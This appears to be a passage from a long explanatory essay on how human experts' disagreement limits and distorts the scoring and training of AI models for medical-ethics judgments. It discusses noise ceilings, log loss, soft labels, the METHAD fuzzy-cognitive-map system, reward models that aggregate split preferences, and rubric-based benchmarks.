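Using kappa this way is an approximation. For two-option verdicts coded as 0 and 1, Fleiss' kappa is close to the intraclass correlation for a single rater. But the formula assumes the same amount of noise in every case, and votes vary more when experts are evenly split. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) derives a version of the ceiling that allows the noise to differ between items, and demonstrates it on ratings of speech quality.

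Reliability is also the expected correlation between two separate panels of the same size. Two panels of five physicians would correlate at about 0.62, while a perfect model would correlate with either panel at 0.79. As with matching verdicts, the model can agree with a panel more closely than a second panel does because the model's answers contain no noise.

Larger panels raise the ceiling quickly at first and then slowly. At a single-rater reliability of 0.244, a panel needs about 28 members for its average rating to reach a reliability of 0.90. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected human ratings of meaning, gives similar numbers, with about 14 raters per item without context and 25 to 29 with it.

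A ceiling like this can show whether a low score comes from disagreement among the raters or from the model's errors. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, built a system that estimates how safe a street feels from photographs, and checked it against 3,669 ratings of 494 images by people in the area. Its predictions correlated with the average ratings at only 0.262. The raters disagreed a good deal, but the ceiling was still 0.737, so their disagreement explains only part of the low score. The ceiling is lower for a model whose answers are unstable. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates this adjusted ceiling as the square root of the product of the human reliability and the model's reliability. If retrained copies of a model correlated with each other at 0.81, the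 ceiling against 25 physicians would fall from 0.94 to about 0.85.

Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the raters in half and correlating the two halves' average ratings, or by measuring how much ratings of the same item vary and subtracting that variation as noise. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), which compares such methods on recordings of brain activity, notes that both assume independent noise. But consultants who trained together may deviate in the same direction. Both methods would then count the shared deviation as signal, and adding more consultants like them would not remove it.

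### Predicting the whole split

A model can also give a probability for each option, such as 72% for stopping dialysis and 28% for continuing. The usual score for such predictions is log loss. If the model gives probability *q<sub>j</sub>* to the option that a randomly drawn expert chose, its loss is −log<sub>2</sub> *q<sub>j</sub>* bits. The average over experts is

$$-\sum_j p_j\log_2 q_j = -\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j + \sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

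The first term on the right is the entropy of the experts' split. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the experts' shares. A model's expected loss therefore cannot be lower than the entropy, which is 0.855 bits for the 18–7 split.

A model that is too confident does much worse. If it gives 90% to the leading option, its expected loss is 1.04 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit it would get for giving each option 50%. At 99%, the loss is 1.87 bits. All of these models except the 50–50 one rank the same option first, so each would match a randomly chosen physician 72% of the time. Log loss separates them because expected loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the split among experts. Developers can train a model to match that split by using soft labels.

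### The belief that human agreement is the limit

The idea that models can't beat the human agreement rate was common in language processing research, where people label texts to train and test software. Boguslav and Cohen (2017) tried to trace its origin in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*. They found several papers by prominent researchers that stated it, but none cited a source, and a professional literature search didn't find one either. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that scored above the human agreement rate. In one of those papers, on detecting deception in real trials, people did only slightly better than chance.

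These comparisons are rough because most set a kappa for agreement between people beside an F1 score for the system, and the two measures coincide only in certain tasks. F1 combines the share of the system's positive answers that were right with the share of actual positives it found. Across all the systems Boguslav and Cohen examined, including those that fell short of human agreement, the median performance was 0.64 and the median human agreement was 0.75. Performance also tended to be higher where people agreed more. A researcher who saw mostly results like these could easily conclude that human agreement limits performance, when the results show only that the two are correlated.

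The most defensible statement they quote is that human agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". If experts contradict each other, their verdicts make it harder to tell how good a model is, even when the model is excellent.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. Each item had a single numerical feature, and two simulated annotators were more likely to label an item "yes" when that feature was higher. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels then labeled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

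This result follows from the same arithmetic as the 18–7 split, because the model always gives the likelier answer while the annotators sometimes give the less likely one. It doesn't show that the model learned any truth the annotators missed, since the simulation contains no truth beyond the annotators' own tendencies.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by making one annotator readier to say yes than the other, making both more consistent, hiding a relevant feature from the model and adding noise to its answers. The model still matched the annotators better than they matched each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. Giving the annotators different thresholds increased the model's advantage, because it learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to each other. The exceptions were mainly combinations where the hidden feature was important and the model's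 answers were noisy. In ethics consultation, a model that reads only a short case summary could miss a good deal that the consultants knew.

*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) objects that a classifier that beats a reasonable model of a human may only be learning the noise in a dataset. That can happen if the same experts' verdicts, or verdicts they reached together, appear in both training and testing, but not if new experts make independent mistakes, because nothing in the training data predicts those mistakes.

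Many recent papers compare a model with people's pooled answers but compare people with each other, which exaggerates how well the model does. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that a language model matched the majority's view of which argument was more persuasive 72.0% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56.0% of the time. But on average, 65.2% of people were in the majority, so some of the model's lead comes from the easier target. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect directly. With the texts and the models' answers unchanged, replacing three individual coders with their majority vote raised agreement with the models by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha.

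An average rating is also easier to match than a single rater's. If two raters score a figure's quality as 2 and 5, they are three points apart, but a model that answers 3 or 4 is within a point of their average. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), raters of scientific figures were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, and the model was within one point of their average 93.4% of the time. The paper rightly warns against calling such a result superhuman.

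A fairer way to score a person is to leave one rater out and compare that rater with everyone else. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) describes the result as a typical annotator's performance but also calls it a ceiling. The true ceiling can be much higher. At a single-rater reliability of 0.244, one physician would correlate at about 0.46 with the average of 24 others, while a perfect model could reach 0.94 with the average of all 25. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) similarly used agreement between individual and pooled human judgments as an upper bound. On a set of recipes, GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.78, above the supposed maximum of 0.65. On most of the paper's other datasets with such a bound, the models stayed below it.

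Even the leave-one-out calculation is easy to get wrong. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had panels of five designers choose between pairs of AI-generated designs, and reported a leave-one-out ceiling of 0.741. Their formula is actually the leading share, which counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. In a 3–2 split, a designer on the winning side leaves a 2–2 tie behind when removed, and one on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority. The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. If ties count as half, the true leave-one-out score is

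$$0.173 + 0.8\times0.361 + 0.3\times0.466 \approx 0.60$$

The model that Zhu and colleagues trained scored 0.611, so it did about as well as a typical designer, not much worse as they thought. (The comparison isn't exact, because the model faced the majority of all five designers.)

Their second ceiling, 0.767, assumes that a perfect model could do no better than chance on 3–2 splits. But if 70% of designers in general prefer one design, a 3–2 vote will favour it 70% of the time, so a model that predicts the general preference can do better than chance. The published vote counts roughly fit a population that splits about 70–30 on every pair. In that case, a model that always picked the more popular design would match the panel's majority about 83% of the time. Zhu and colleagues treat any accuracy above 0.78 as suspect, which could lead someone to reject a valid result.

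### Ceilings estimated from a few raters

All these formulas use the true shares, but researchers see only the verdicts of a panel. Small panels look more united than the population they come from. If experts in general split 50–50, a panel of three will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split 2–1 otherwise, so its leading share will average 75%. With a true split of 72–28, the leading share averages 80%, and the entropy averages 0.56 bits instead of 0.855. A developer who treated these panel figures as the population's would set the ceiling too high and overestimate how much the model could improve.

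Statisticians have several corrections for this, but they give very different answers. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) tested them on a large set of texts that people had labelled for emotion, with an average of 3.41 labels each. In a seven-category version, the raw labels implied that a perfect model would fail to match a random annotator 25.8% of the time. One correction raised that to 39.1%. The classifier under test had an error rate of 38.8%, so it could cut its errors by a third according to the raw estimate, but had no room to improve according to the corrected one.

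Inoshita also tried to remove careless answers by assuming that annotators sometimes respond at random. The estimated share of the classifier's errors that were unavoidable then ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The true share cannot exceed 100%, so at least one estimate was wrong. The only claim that held under every method was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. Many studies of ethical judgment have panels little bigger than these, and their ceilings deserve the same caution.

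Correlations have a similar problem. Researchers sometimes divide a model's correlation by the ceiling to estimate how well the model would correlate with perfectly reliable ratings. Suppose a model correlates with single physicians at 0.30. If the physicians' reliability is 0.244, the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.49, and the corrected correlation is 0.30 / 0.49 = 0.61. But if a small study had put the reliability at 0.10, the corrected figure would be 0.95, and a mediocre model would look nearly perfect. *Measured or Real?* (2026) proposes making this correction only when a statistical test shows that the reliability is above zero, and then using the upper end of its confidence interval, so that any error is likely to make the correction too small.

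### How a model can be more accurate than its teachers

Suppose every case has one right answer, each expert finds it 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two experts will then agree on 0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 58% of cases. A developer collects one verdict on each of several thousand cases and trains a model on them. Among cases that are alike in the ways that matter, about 70% of the labels will be right. A model that learns the most common verdict for each kind of case will therefore be right nearly every time, even though each expert was wrong in 30% of cases.

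A model that is nearly always right will still score only about 70% against new verdicts from the experts it learned from, if those experts are wrong in 30% of comparisons. Scoring it against the majority verdict of a large panel would give a figure closer to its true accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against pooled human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the true labels, which are not observed.

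That bound fails if the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose 95% of experts give the right verdict on 80 of 100 cases, but a widespread misconception leads 95% of them to give the wrong verdict on the other 20. Pairs of experts agree 90.5% of the time in both groups of cases. Anyone who assumed independent errors would conclude that the experts were 95% accurate, when they are right 77% of the time. A model that always gives the leading verdict will match a given expert 95% of the time but be right in only 80 cases. A larger panel would only make the 20 wrong verdicts look more certain.

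Even a narrow misconception among experts can mislead a model trained on their judgments. If experts often underestimate what patients with early dementia can decide, but judge other patients well, their overall accuracy could still be high. Because their errors depend on a feature included in the model's input, the model would learn them as if they were correct. Bavaresco and colleagues make a related point about evaluation, that people and models may appear aligned because similar biases affect both.

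### Two explanations of the same split

When experts divide 70–30 on a case, the experts may be aiming at one right answer that each has a 70% chance of finding. Or the profession may be divided, with 70% holding one considered view and 30% another. If we draw *n* experts at random, the chance that *m* of them choose the leading option is the same under both explanations:

$$\binom{n}{m}\,0.7^m\,0.3^{\,n-m}$$

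Any statistic computed only from the votes on that case, including the agreement rate and the entropy, will therefore look the same. A bigger panel would measure the 70% more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is true.

The meaning of a model's score depends on whether there is one right answer despite the experts' disagreement. If there is, a model that always gives the experts' most common answer could be right every time, and a 70% match with individual experts would then understate its accuracy by 30 points. If the profession is divided, there may be no single right answer for the model to find. The model can still learn what share of experts holds each view, and its log loss would measure how well it had done so.

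Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, show how much can depend on this assumption. They asked travel experts to compare pairs of itineraries, three experts to a pair, and pairs of experts agreed 71.69% of the time. They then assumed that each comparison had one true answer out of three possible ones, and that experts who missed it were equally likely to give either of the others. If each expert is right with probability *r*, then

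$$r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{2} = 0.7169$$

and *r* is about 0.839. Their automatic scorer agreed with the experts' labels 60.29% of the time, which the same assumption converts to 68.9% agreement with the truth. The correction is probably too large, because those labels were majority votes and its arithmetic treats them as single verdicts. More importantly, if some experts simply like busier holidays than others, no true answer exists for the scorer to match 68.9% of the time.

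Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to the habit of assuming that each item has one correct label. In her view, people label the same item differently partly because some questions are subjective or have several plausible answers, and treating the variation as noise discards that information. Some of the variation is noise, however. When Inoshita tried to remove careless answers, the estimated ambiguity of irony and offensiveness fell considerably, at least by the most cautious method.

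Researchers can learn more about disagreement by collecting more than one vote from each expert. Zhu and colleagues had each designer rank four images, then looked for cycles in which the majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. They expected more cycles than chance if the designers belonged to factions with unrelated tastes, and fewer if the designers shared a weak common taste. Random rankings would produce cycles for 21.1% of prompts. The rates for their nine criteria ranged from 6.2% to 15.0%, and four were significantly below chance. They concluded that factions did not explain the disagreement.

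The test can't rule out the simplest division, into two camps. If each camp has its own fixed ranking, one of them always has at least three of the five designers, so the majority's preferences follow that camp's ranking and contain no cycles. An ethics case with two options can't produce a cycle either.

Asking the same experts again is more useful. If each answer were an independent attempt with a 70% chance of being right, an expert would repeat her own verdict only 58% of the time, whereas an expert with a settled view would always repeat hers. The lay people whom Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned twice, a week apart, stayed on the same side 86% of the time, which is too often for independent attempts of that kind. Researchers could also check whether the same experts end up in the minority together on similar cases, as they would if they shared a settled view. Independent mistakes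 would spread the minority votes among different people.

Neither check can distinguish a defensible minority view from a persistent mistake, such as one caused by a gap in a consultant's knowledge of the law. Researchers still need the experts' reasons to tell the two apart.

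## Training a model on experts' verdicts

Developers who train a model on ethicists' verdicts must decide how to handle cases on which the ethicists disagree. MedEthEx, an early system that Anderson, Anderson and Armen described in 2006, avoided the problem by learning from a single professional medical ethicist. Schuster and Kilov (2025) note in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that the system needed a definite answer for every training case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. A more ambitious system, METHAD, drew on many people's answers but still recorded only one answer per case.

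### How METHAD works

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD as a pilot for a program that advises on whether to start, continue or withdraw a treatment. The user enters 20 facts about the case, such as how much longer the patient might live with the treatment, how likely that gain is, what the risks are and whether the patient can make her own decisions.

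These facts feed a small network called a fuzzy cognitive map, with 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and an S-shaped function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle. An output node then gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly for it). When a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment, for example, the output first rises because the benefit is large and the risk small, then falls as the effect of the refusal spreads through the network.

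The ethicists on the team advised on which nodes to include and how to connect them, and a genetic algorithm found the weights. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, keeps the sets whose outputs come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them, makes a few random changes, and repeats until the results stop improving.

### Where its answers came from

The training data were 69 cases from published collections. Meier and colleagues rejected court judgments because courts weigh matters irrelevant to ethics, and public surveys because a survey can't convey the detail of a clinical case. The collections often suggested a preferred solution. Where they didn't, the institute's ethics team specified what clinical ethics committees would most likely decide.

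Meier, Hein and colleagues write on the project's web page, *METHAD*, that each label records whether "human ethicists endorsed the intervention in question or rejected it". This description doesn't distinguish endorsing a treatment from predicting that a committee would endorse it. The prediction may not have a right answer, since the Norwegian committees reached different conclusions about the same case. The main article gives no procedure for settling differences within the team, and doesn't say how many of the 69 labels the team supplied. Labels could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a label of 0.6 could record a division of opinion, but it could equally mean that everyone was mildly in favour.

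METHAD has no node for justice. Meier and colleagues left it out because theories of fair distribution conflict, countries base their health systems on different theories, and choosing among them would have built political assumptions into the program. Its recommendations are therefore based only on the individual patient, and the user has to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

### How often it matched the ethicists

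The researchers trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, rotating the cases so that each was in a test set once. With any output of 0.5 or more counted as a yes, METHAD's answers matched the labels in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Its output differed from the label by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing.

In a companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (2022), Hein, Meier and colleagues say the model approximates their ethicists' answers "fairly well". It is hard to be more precise, because with only 69 cases, the 95% confidence interval around the model's 75% score runs from about 64% to 84%. Meier and colleagues also don't report how many labels favoured treatment. If two-thirds did, a program that always recommended treatment would score 67%.

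Test accuracy ranged from 92% for patients' refusals of treatment to 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, a category with only three cases. The score for refusals was high even though METHAD had at first recommended treating competent patients against their will, with outputs 0.3 to 0.6 above the labels. In most of the training cases, patients wanted the treatments that would help them most, so the algorithm had few examples of what should happen when they didn't. The researchers corrected this by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive. They already knew what the answer should be and changed the data until the program gave it, which is reasonable when nearly all ethicists agree but teaches the program the developers' own side when ethicists are divided.

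### What the critics objected to

In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (2022), Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu argue that a system trained only on committees' verdicts could at best match the committees. They contrast it with software that detects lung cancer better than radiologists. That software learned from scans in which radiologists had missed a cancer that later tests confirmed, but ethics has no equivalent test.

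This objection is too strong as a general claim, because a model can be more accurate than the experts it learns from if their mistakes are independent and it trains on many similar cases. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept something like this when they suggest combining the verdicts of many committees. But the objection applies to METHAD, which had 69 cases spread over seven categories, too few for individual errors to cancel out.

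They also object that the training cases were too easy. A program that has learned to accept short-term pain for a good chance of recovery may not give sound guidance on a case like Charlie Gard's, where the question was whether a tiny chance of an acceptable life justified three months of painful intensive care. For such cases they propose using the program only to show which weights lead to treatment and which lead to stopping. A committee could then see what its members disagree about, even if nobody trusts the program's recommendation.

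Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that METHAD has no neutral midpoint and so leans towards intervention. METHAD does count an output of exactly 0.5 as approval, but this should be rare, so the rule can cause little bias. A bigger problem is that outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 become opposite recommendations, though both mean the case is close. Meier and colleagues had suggested examining borderline outputs more closely, which would help if users see the number and not just a yes or no.

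Coin and Dubljević also point out that many of the inputs are subjective. Two doctors who rate a patient's capacity differently can get different recommendations from the same weights, even when nobody disputes the training labels. They also argue that METHAD counts consequences twice, once as benefits and once as harms. Having two nodes for consequences needn't double their influence, because the algorithm fits the weights to the labels, but the early trouble with refusals shows that consequences could overwhelm autonomy.

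The omission of justice drew the harshest criticism. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) call any such system unethical if it ignores justice, because unequal access to care affects the decisions it would advise on. Meier and colleagues had argued that the distribution of resources matters little in most individual cases. That may be true in a ward with spare beds, but in a full intensive care unit, a program that leaves out the next patient who needs a bed in effect gives justice a weight of zero, which is as much a political choice as any other weight would be.

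METHAD's developers answered some of the commentaries on their work in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they separated objections to how they had developed METHAD from the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems. Their original article had already ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future and suggested teaching as one application. The wider debate has had little evidence to draw on, since only one of the 44 publications that Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* reported empirical research.

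### METHAD and chatbots

Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, compares METHAD with chatbots but doesn't score them against each other, because METHAD takes numbers as input and chatbots take text. The comparison relies on a 2023 test in which ChatGPT considered a woman in labour who refused a caesarean section. Meier faults the answer for treating overriding her refusal for her own sake as equivalent to overriding it to protect the baby. METHAD's worst early mistakes also involved refusals by competent patients.

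Meier defends METHAD mainly by arguing that it recommends a definite course of action, while chatbots often list considerations and leave the user to choose. More recent evidence weakens that contrast, since the models Chandak and colleagues tested on VALUEPRISM nearly always recommended an option even when they weren't told to choose. METHAD is still more transparent, because anyone can inspect its 54 weights, whereas a chatbot's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

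### Four ways to use a split vote

Suppose 18 of 25 physicians say to continue a patient's intensive care and the other seven say to stop it. A developer who wants to train a model on this case has at least four options.

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is a majority vote. The developer labels the case "continue", and the model learns which option tends to win in cases like this one. The label doesn't record that seven physicians disagreed, and a 13–12 vote would have produced the same label as a unanimous one. Training also pushes the model towards certainty, because its log loss on this label keeps falling as the probability it gives to continuing approaches 1. The model will remain uncertain only if similar cases in the training set have the opposite label.

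A model that assigns 99% probability to continuing has a loss of only 0.0145 bits on each of the 18 physicians who chose continuing, but 6.64 bits on each of the seven who did not, for an average of 1.87. A model that assigns 72% has losses of 0.47 and 1.84 bits, for an average of 0.86. Both models recommend continuing, so the difference matters only if someone uses the probability, for instance to decide which cases need a second opinion.

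With soft labels, the developer gives the whole 72–28 split to the model, which learns to predict how physicians would divide. This requires no special software, because entering the case 25 times, with 18 labels for continuing and seven for stopping, gives the same average loss as entering it once with the soft label. However, the soft label includes every careless or ill-informed vote, and the method needs a fairly large panel. Even with 25 physicians, the standard error of the 72% is about nine percentage points, and a panel of three can only split 3–0 or 2–1.

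Soft labels also omit who cast each vote, so nobody can tell from them whether the same physicians are repeatedly in the minority together.

A developer can keep this information by training one predictor per expert on that expert's own verdicts. The 25 predictors can then vote on a new case, and the developer can change the mix, for example by giving the nurses' predictors more votes if the panel had too few nurses. But each predictor has little training data. In the VALUEPRISM study, each physician answered only 50 cases, and estimates of their individual values were noisy even with just four weights per person. Developers can reduce the problem by training one network that shares most of its parameters across experts and has a separate output for each.

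The method of combining the predictions also matters. Suppose all 25 predictors give continuing treatment a 60% chance. Counting each one's likelier answer produces a 25–0 vote, a consensus that none of them predicted, while averaging the probabilities gives 60–40.

The last option is to have the physicians discuss the case until they agree, and train the model on their joint answer. Discussion can correct mistakes that the other three methods preserve. If the seven had misread the patient's advance directive, someone could point this out, and the vote might become 25–0 for good reasons. But it might also become unanimous because the most senior physician spoke first, and the label would be the same. Groups can also settle on a compromise that few members wanted, as the Japanese experts may have done when they combined two plans for feeding Mineko Sakata. If the physicians can't agree, the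 developer will probably drop the case, and the model won't be trained on the kind of dilemma where it most needs to be cautious.

If developers record each expert's verdict and reasons both before and after the discussion, they can build any of the four kinds of label later. They can't recover the other three if they keep only the consensus.

### Learning from individual choices about kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' choices with people's and then tested what models learn from individual choices. In 14 scenarios with two patients and one kidney, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. The models agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often disagreed with the majority when people were divided.

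The researchers then trained four open-weight models on the choices of 132 people from an earlier experiment. Each person had decided 40 cases, in which the two patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers used 30 of each person's answers for training, 3,960 in all, and the other ten for testing. The best of the four models, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58.0% of the test answers before this training and 76.7% after it. A decision tree, a much simpler program trained only on these choices, correctly predicted 77.6%.

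Dickerson and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign that the models could not learn people's subtler preferences. Disagreement among the 132 people could also explain many of them. The models' inputs described the two patients but not the person choosing, so a model could not predict different answers from two people facing the same pair. A small neural network reached 76.6%. Three very different programs all reached about 77%, which suggests that they may have been close to the highest accuracy possible with those inputs.

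In a second version, people could also choose to flip a coin. None of the models chose this before training. After training they chose it often, but in over 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. In over 75% of the cases where the person chose a coin flip, the models did not. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when to be undecided.

The figures don't quite establish that. Suppose a quarter of people would flip the coin in any given case, and a model also flips it a quarter of the time. The model's rate of indecision is right, yet 75% of its coin flips will fall on cases where the person made a choice, and it will miss 75% of the person's coin flips. A fairer test would group similar cases and compare how often people and models flipped the coin in each group.

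The coin option is still useful, because a forced choice can make undecided people look like a minority with a firm opinion. An 18–7 vote could come from 11 physicians who are sure about continuing and 14 who have no preference and split evenly. The soft label would then be 72–28 even though no physician firmly favoured stopping. People may also choose the coin for different reasons, such as thinking both patients equally deserving or not wanting to be responsible for the outcome. The models rarely chose any of the alternative wordings the researchers tried, including a request for more information.

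### One reward score for many people

Chatbots usually learn values from comparisons instead of from labelled cases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The chatbot then trains to produce responses that score well. A common formula for the reward model is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

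where *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the two scores. If 72% of reviewers prefer advice A, the gap between the scores comes to ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94. The reward model still contains the split at this stage, but the next stage can remove it. A chatbot that trains only to maximise its score should give advice A every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which softens the effect.

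Schuster and Kilov quote a 2023 paper in which Casper, Davies and colleagues warn that current techniques treat differences between reviewers as noise, so that "the majority wins". The majority does win when there are only two options, but with three or more, the pooled score can favour an option that most people would reject in a direct comparison.

Suppose reviewers compare three recommendations about dialysis for an unconscious man: stop now, try another week, or continue indefinitely. Sixty percent of the reviewers rank them in that order. The other 40% rank trying another week first, continuing indefinitely second and stopping last. The table shows how often each recommendation would win.

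| Recommendation | Against stopping | Against a trial | Against continuing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Try another week | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Continue indefinitely | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the reward model is trained on equal numbers of each comparison, it gives the trial the highest score. Its scores imply that 58% of reviewers prefer a trial to stopping, when only 40% do. Without the option of continuing indefinitely, stopping would have scored higher than the trial.

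Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that this is a general feature of the method. When people's preferences depend on something missing from the reward model's input, which the researchers call hidden context, the model's scores rank the options as a Borda count would, by how often each one wins across all the comparisons. This can produce a sensible compromise, such as the trial in the dialysis example, which no reviewer ranks last. But the developers never chose this voting rule, and the single score doesn't show that 40% of the reviewers had quite different priorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range would indicate possible disagreement.

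A more direct remedy is to tell the model whose preferences apply. A hospital would want this anyway, since the patient's values should often decide between two defensible treatments. In the kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues included examples of a person's earlier choices in the prompt, but the models still failed to recover that person's preferences.

### Training on written principles

In another approach, Anthropic's constitutional AI, developers write down the values as a list of principles. In the later stage of training, a model uses these principles to judge which of two responses is better, and its judgments replace human comparisons. People can read the principles and argue about them, which they can't do with a reward model's scores.

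People may not agree on which principles an AI should follow. Schuster and Kilov describe how Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. The voters largely agreed on most of the statements, but they formed two groups that disagreed about some, including whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights.

Agreement on a list of principles would not settle how to apply them. In an example from Schuster and Kilov, the public votes for a set of principles for an AI system that advises judges. After training, the system recommends long prison sentences for minor drug offences because it has learned to give the common good more weight than the needs of marginalised communities. The voters chose both principles but did not choose the weights and could not have predicted them. Schuster and Kilov conclude that the vote does not make the recommendations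 legitimate. This is a high standard, since legislators can't predict every ruling under their laws either. But people can appeal against a judge's ruling, and Schuster and Kilov want people to be able to challenge an AI system's decisions in a similar way, with public oversight and reasons that reflect how the system actually reached them.

Most clinical ethics consultants recognise the same short list of principles, but the VALUEPRISM results show that the list does little to settle how much weight each principle should get. The 12 language models usually mentioned the values on both sides of a dilemma, but all of them gave autonomy less weight than the physicians did. METHAD's developers built three of the four principles into the network and still needed the ethicists' answers to set the weights.

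Developers can write principles that specify how to weigh some considerations against each other. The rule "A competent adult's refusal overrides any medical benefit to her" would have prevented METHAD's early mistakes, and few ethicists would object to it. A rule for the 18–7 case would have to favor one answer. If it followed the majority, the seven physicians who voted to stop would presumably object to it as well, but they could at least read it and argue for changing it.

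## Choosing what a model should be scored against

A model's score means little unless we know what researchers compared its answer with. Suppose 18 of 25 physicians would continue a patient's treatment, seven would stop it, and a model recommends stopping. The model is wrong if researchers score it against the majority but right if they score it against one of the seven. They could also score it on the quality of its reasoning, on whether stopping is legal, or on whether the family finds its advice more useful than the hospital's, and it might do well on all three.

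### One expert, a majority or an exam key

A perfect score against one expert means the model reproduces her verdicts, including her mistakes and any unusual opinions. If two hospitals tested the same models against their own ethicists, they could rank the models differently, and neither would know whether its ethicist was typical. Researchers still compare models with a single expert. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4 with one newspaper columnist, though readers judged the advice.

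A model gets a perfect score against a panel's majority by picking the winning option in every case. On a 13–12 vote, a model can lose a mark for agreeing with 12 of the 25 experts. Mugu and colleagues scored models against the majority of five physicians, so a 3–2 vote can be reversed if one physician changes their mind.

An exam key doesn't show whether anyone voted on the answers. Zelenski, who tested GPT-4o and Claude on commercial exam questions, reports no expert panel behind the answers and cautions that the questions are not validated measures of ethical reasoning. A perfect score means that the model always chose the answer the exam writers wanted. On 17 of the 20 questions Claude got wrong, it chose the most popular wrong answer among human test takers. The key can't show whether Claude shares people's misconceptions or the popular wrong answers are nearly as good as the official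 ones.

Zelenski asked each question at least three times and scored the most frequent answer, which hides some indecision. GPT-4o changed its answer on 30 questions and Claude on 19. In one of Claude's 19, an unconscious patient was receiving a blood transfusion, and his next of kin asked the doctors to stop it for religious reasons. Claude recommended continuing until he was stable in one run, but argued in another that continuing would violate his autonomy. Consultants might well disagree about this case too, but only one answer is scored as correct.

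### A rubric for the reasoning

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on organisations' decisions. In one domain, the models had similar accuracy but differed widely in how well their reasoning followed the organisation's policy. Scoring only the decisions would have hidden this difference.

*PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of reasoning in medical ethics. Its 1,466 open-ended questions come from case commentaries in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Language models extracted three to eight main considerations per case from the commentaries, and medical experts checked and revised them. An automatic grader gives a response one point for each consideration it covers fully and half a point for each it covers partially, then divides the total by the maximum possible. In one case, where discharging the patient and restraining the patient are both clinically valid, a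 response earns points by identifying the conflict between autonomy and the patient's welfare and by comparing the two options.

A perfect score means the response covers everything on the list. Two responses could both cover everything and recommend opposite things. A long response that mentions every principle will also tend to score well. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may confuse fluent writing with good reasoning.

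The list also depends heavily on what one commentary happened to discuss. The reviewers disagreed about only 274 of 6,692 considerations, but they were approving or rejecting a draft. Agreeing that a point is relevant is much easier than thinking of it independently, so their 96% agreement doesn't show that they would have written similar lists.

The rubric measures something that multiple-choice questions do not. Google's Gemma 3 27B model answered 65.5% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly but scored only 40.1 out of 100 on the open-ended ones.

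### Laws and professional codes

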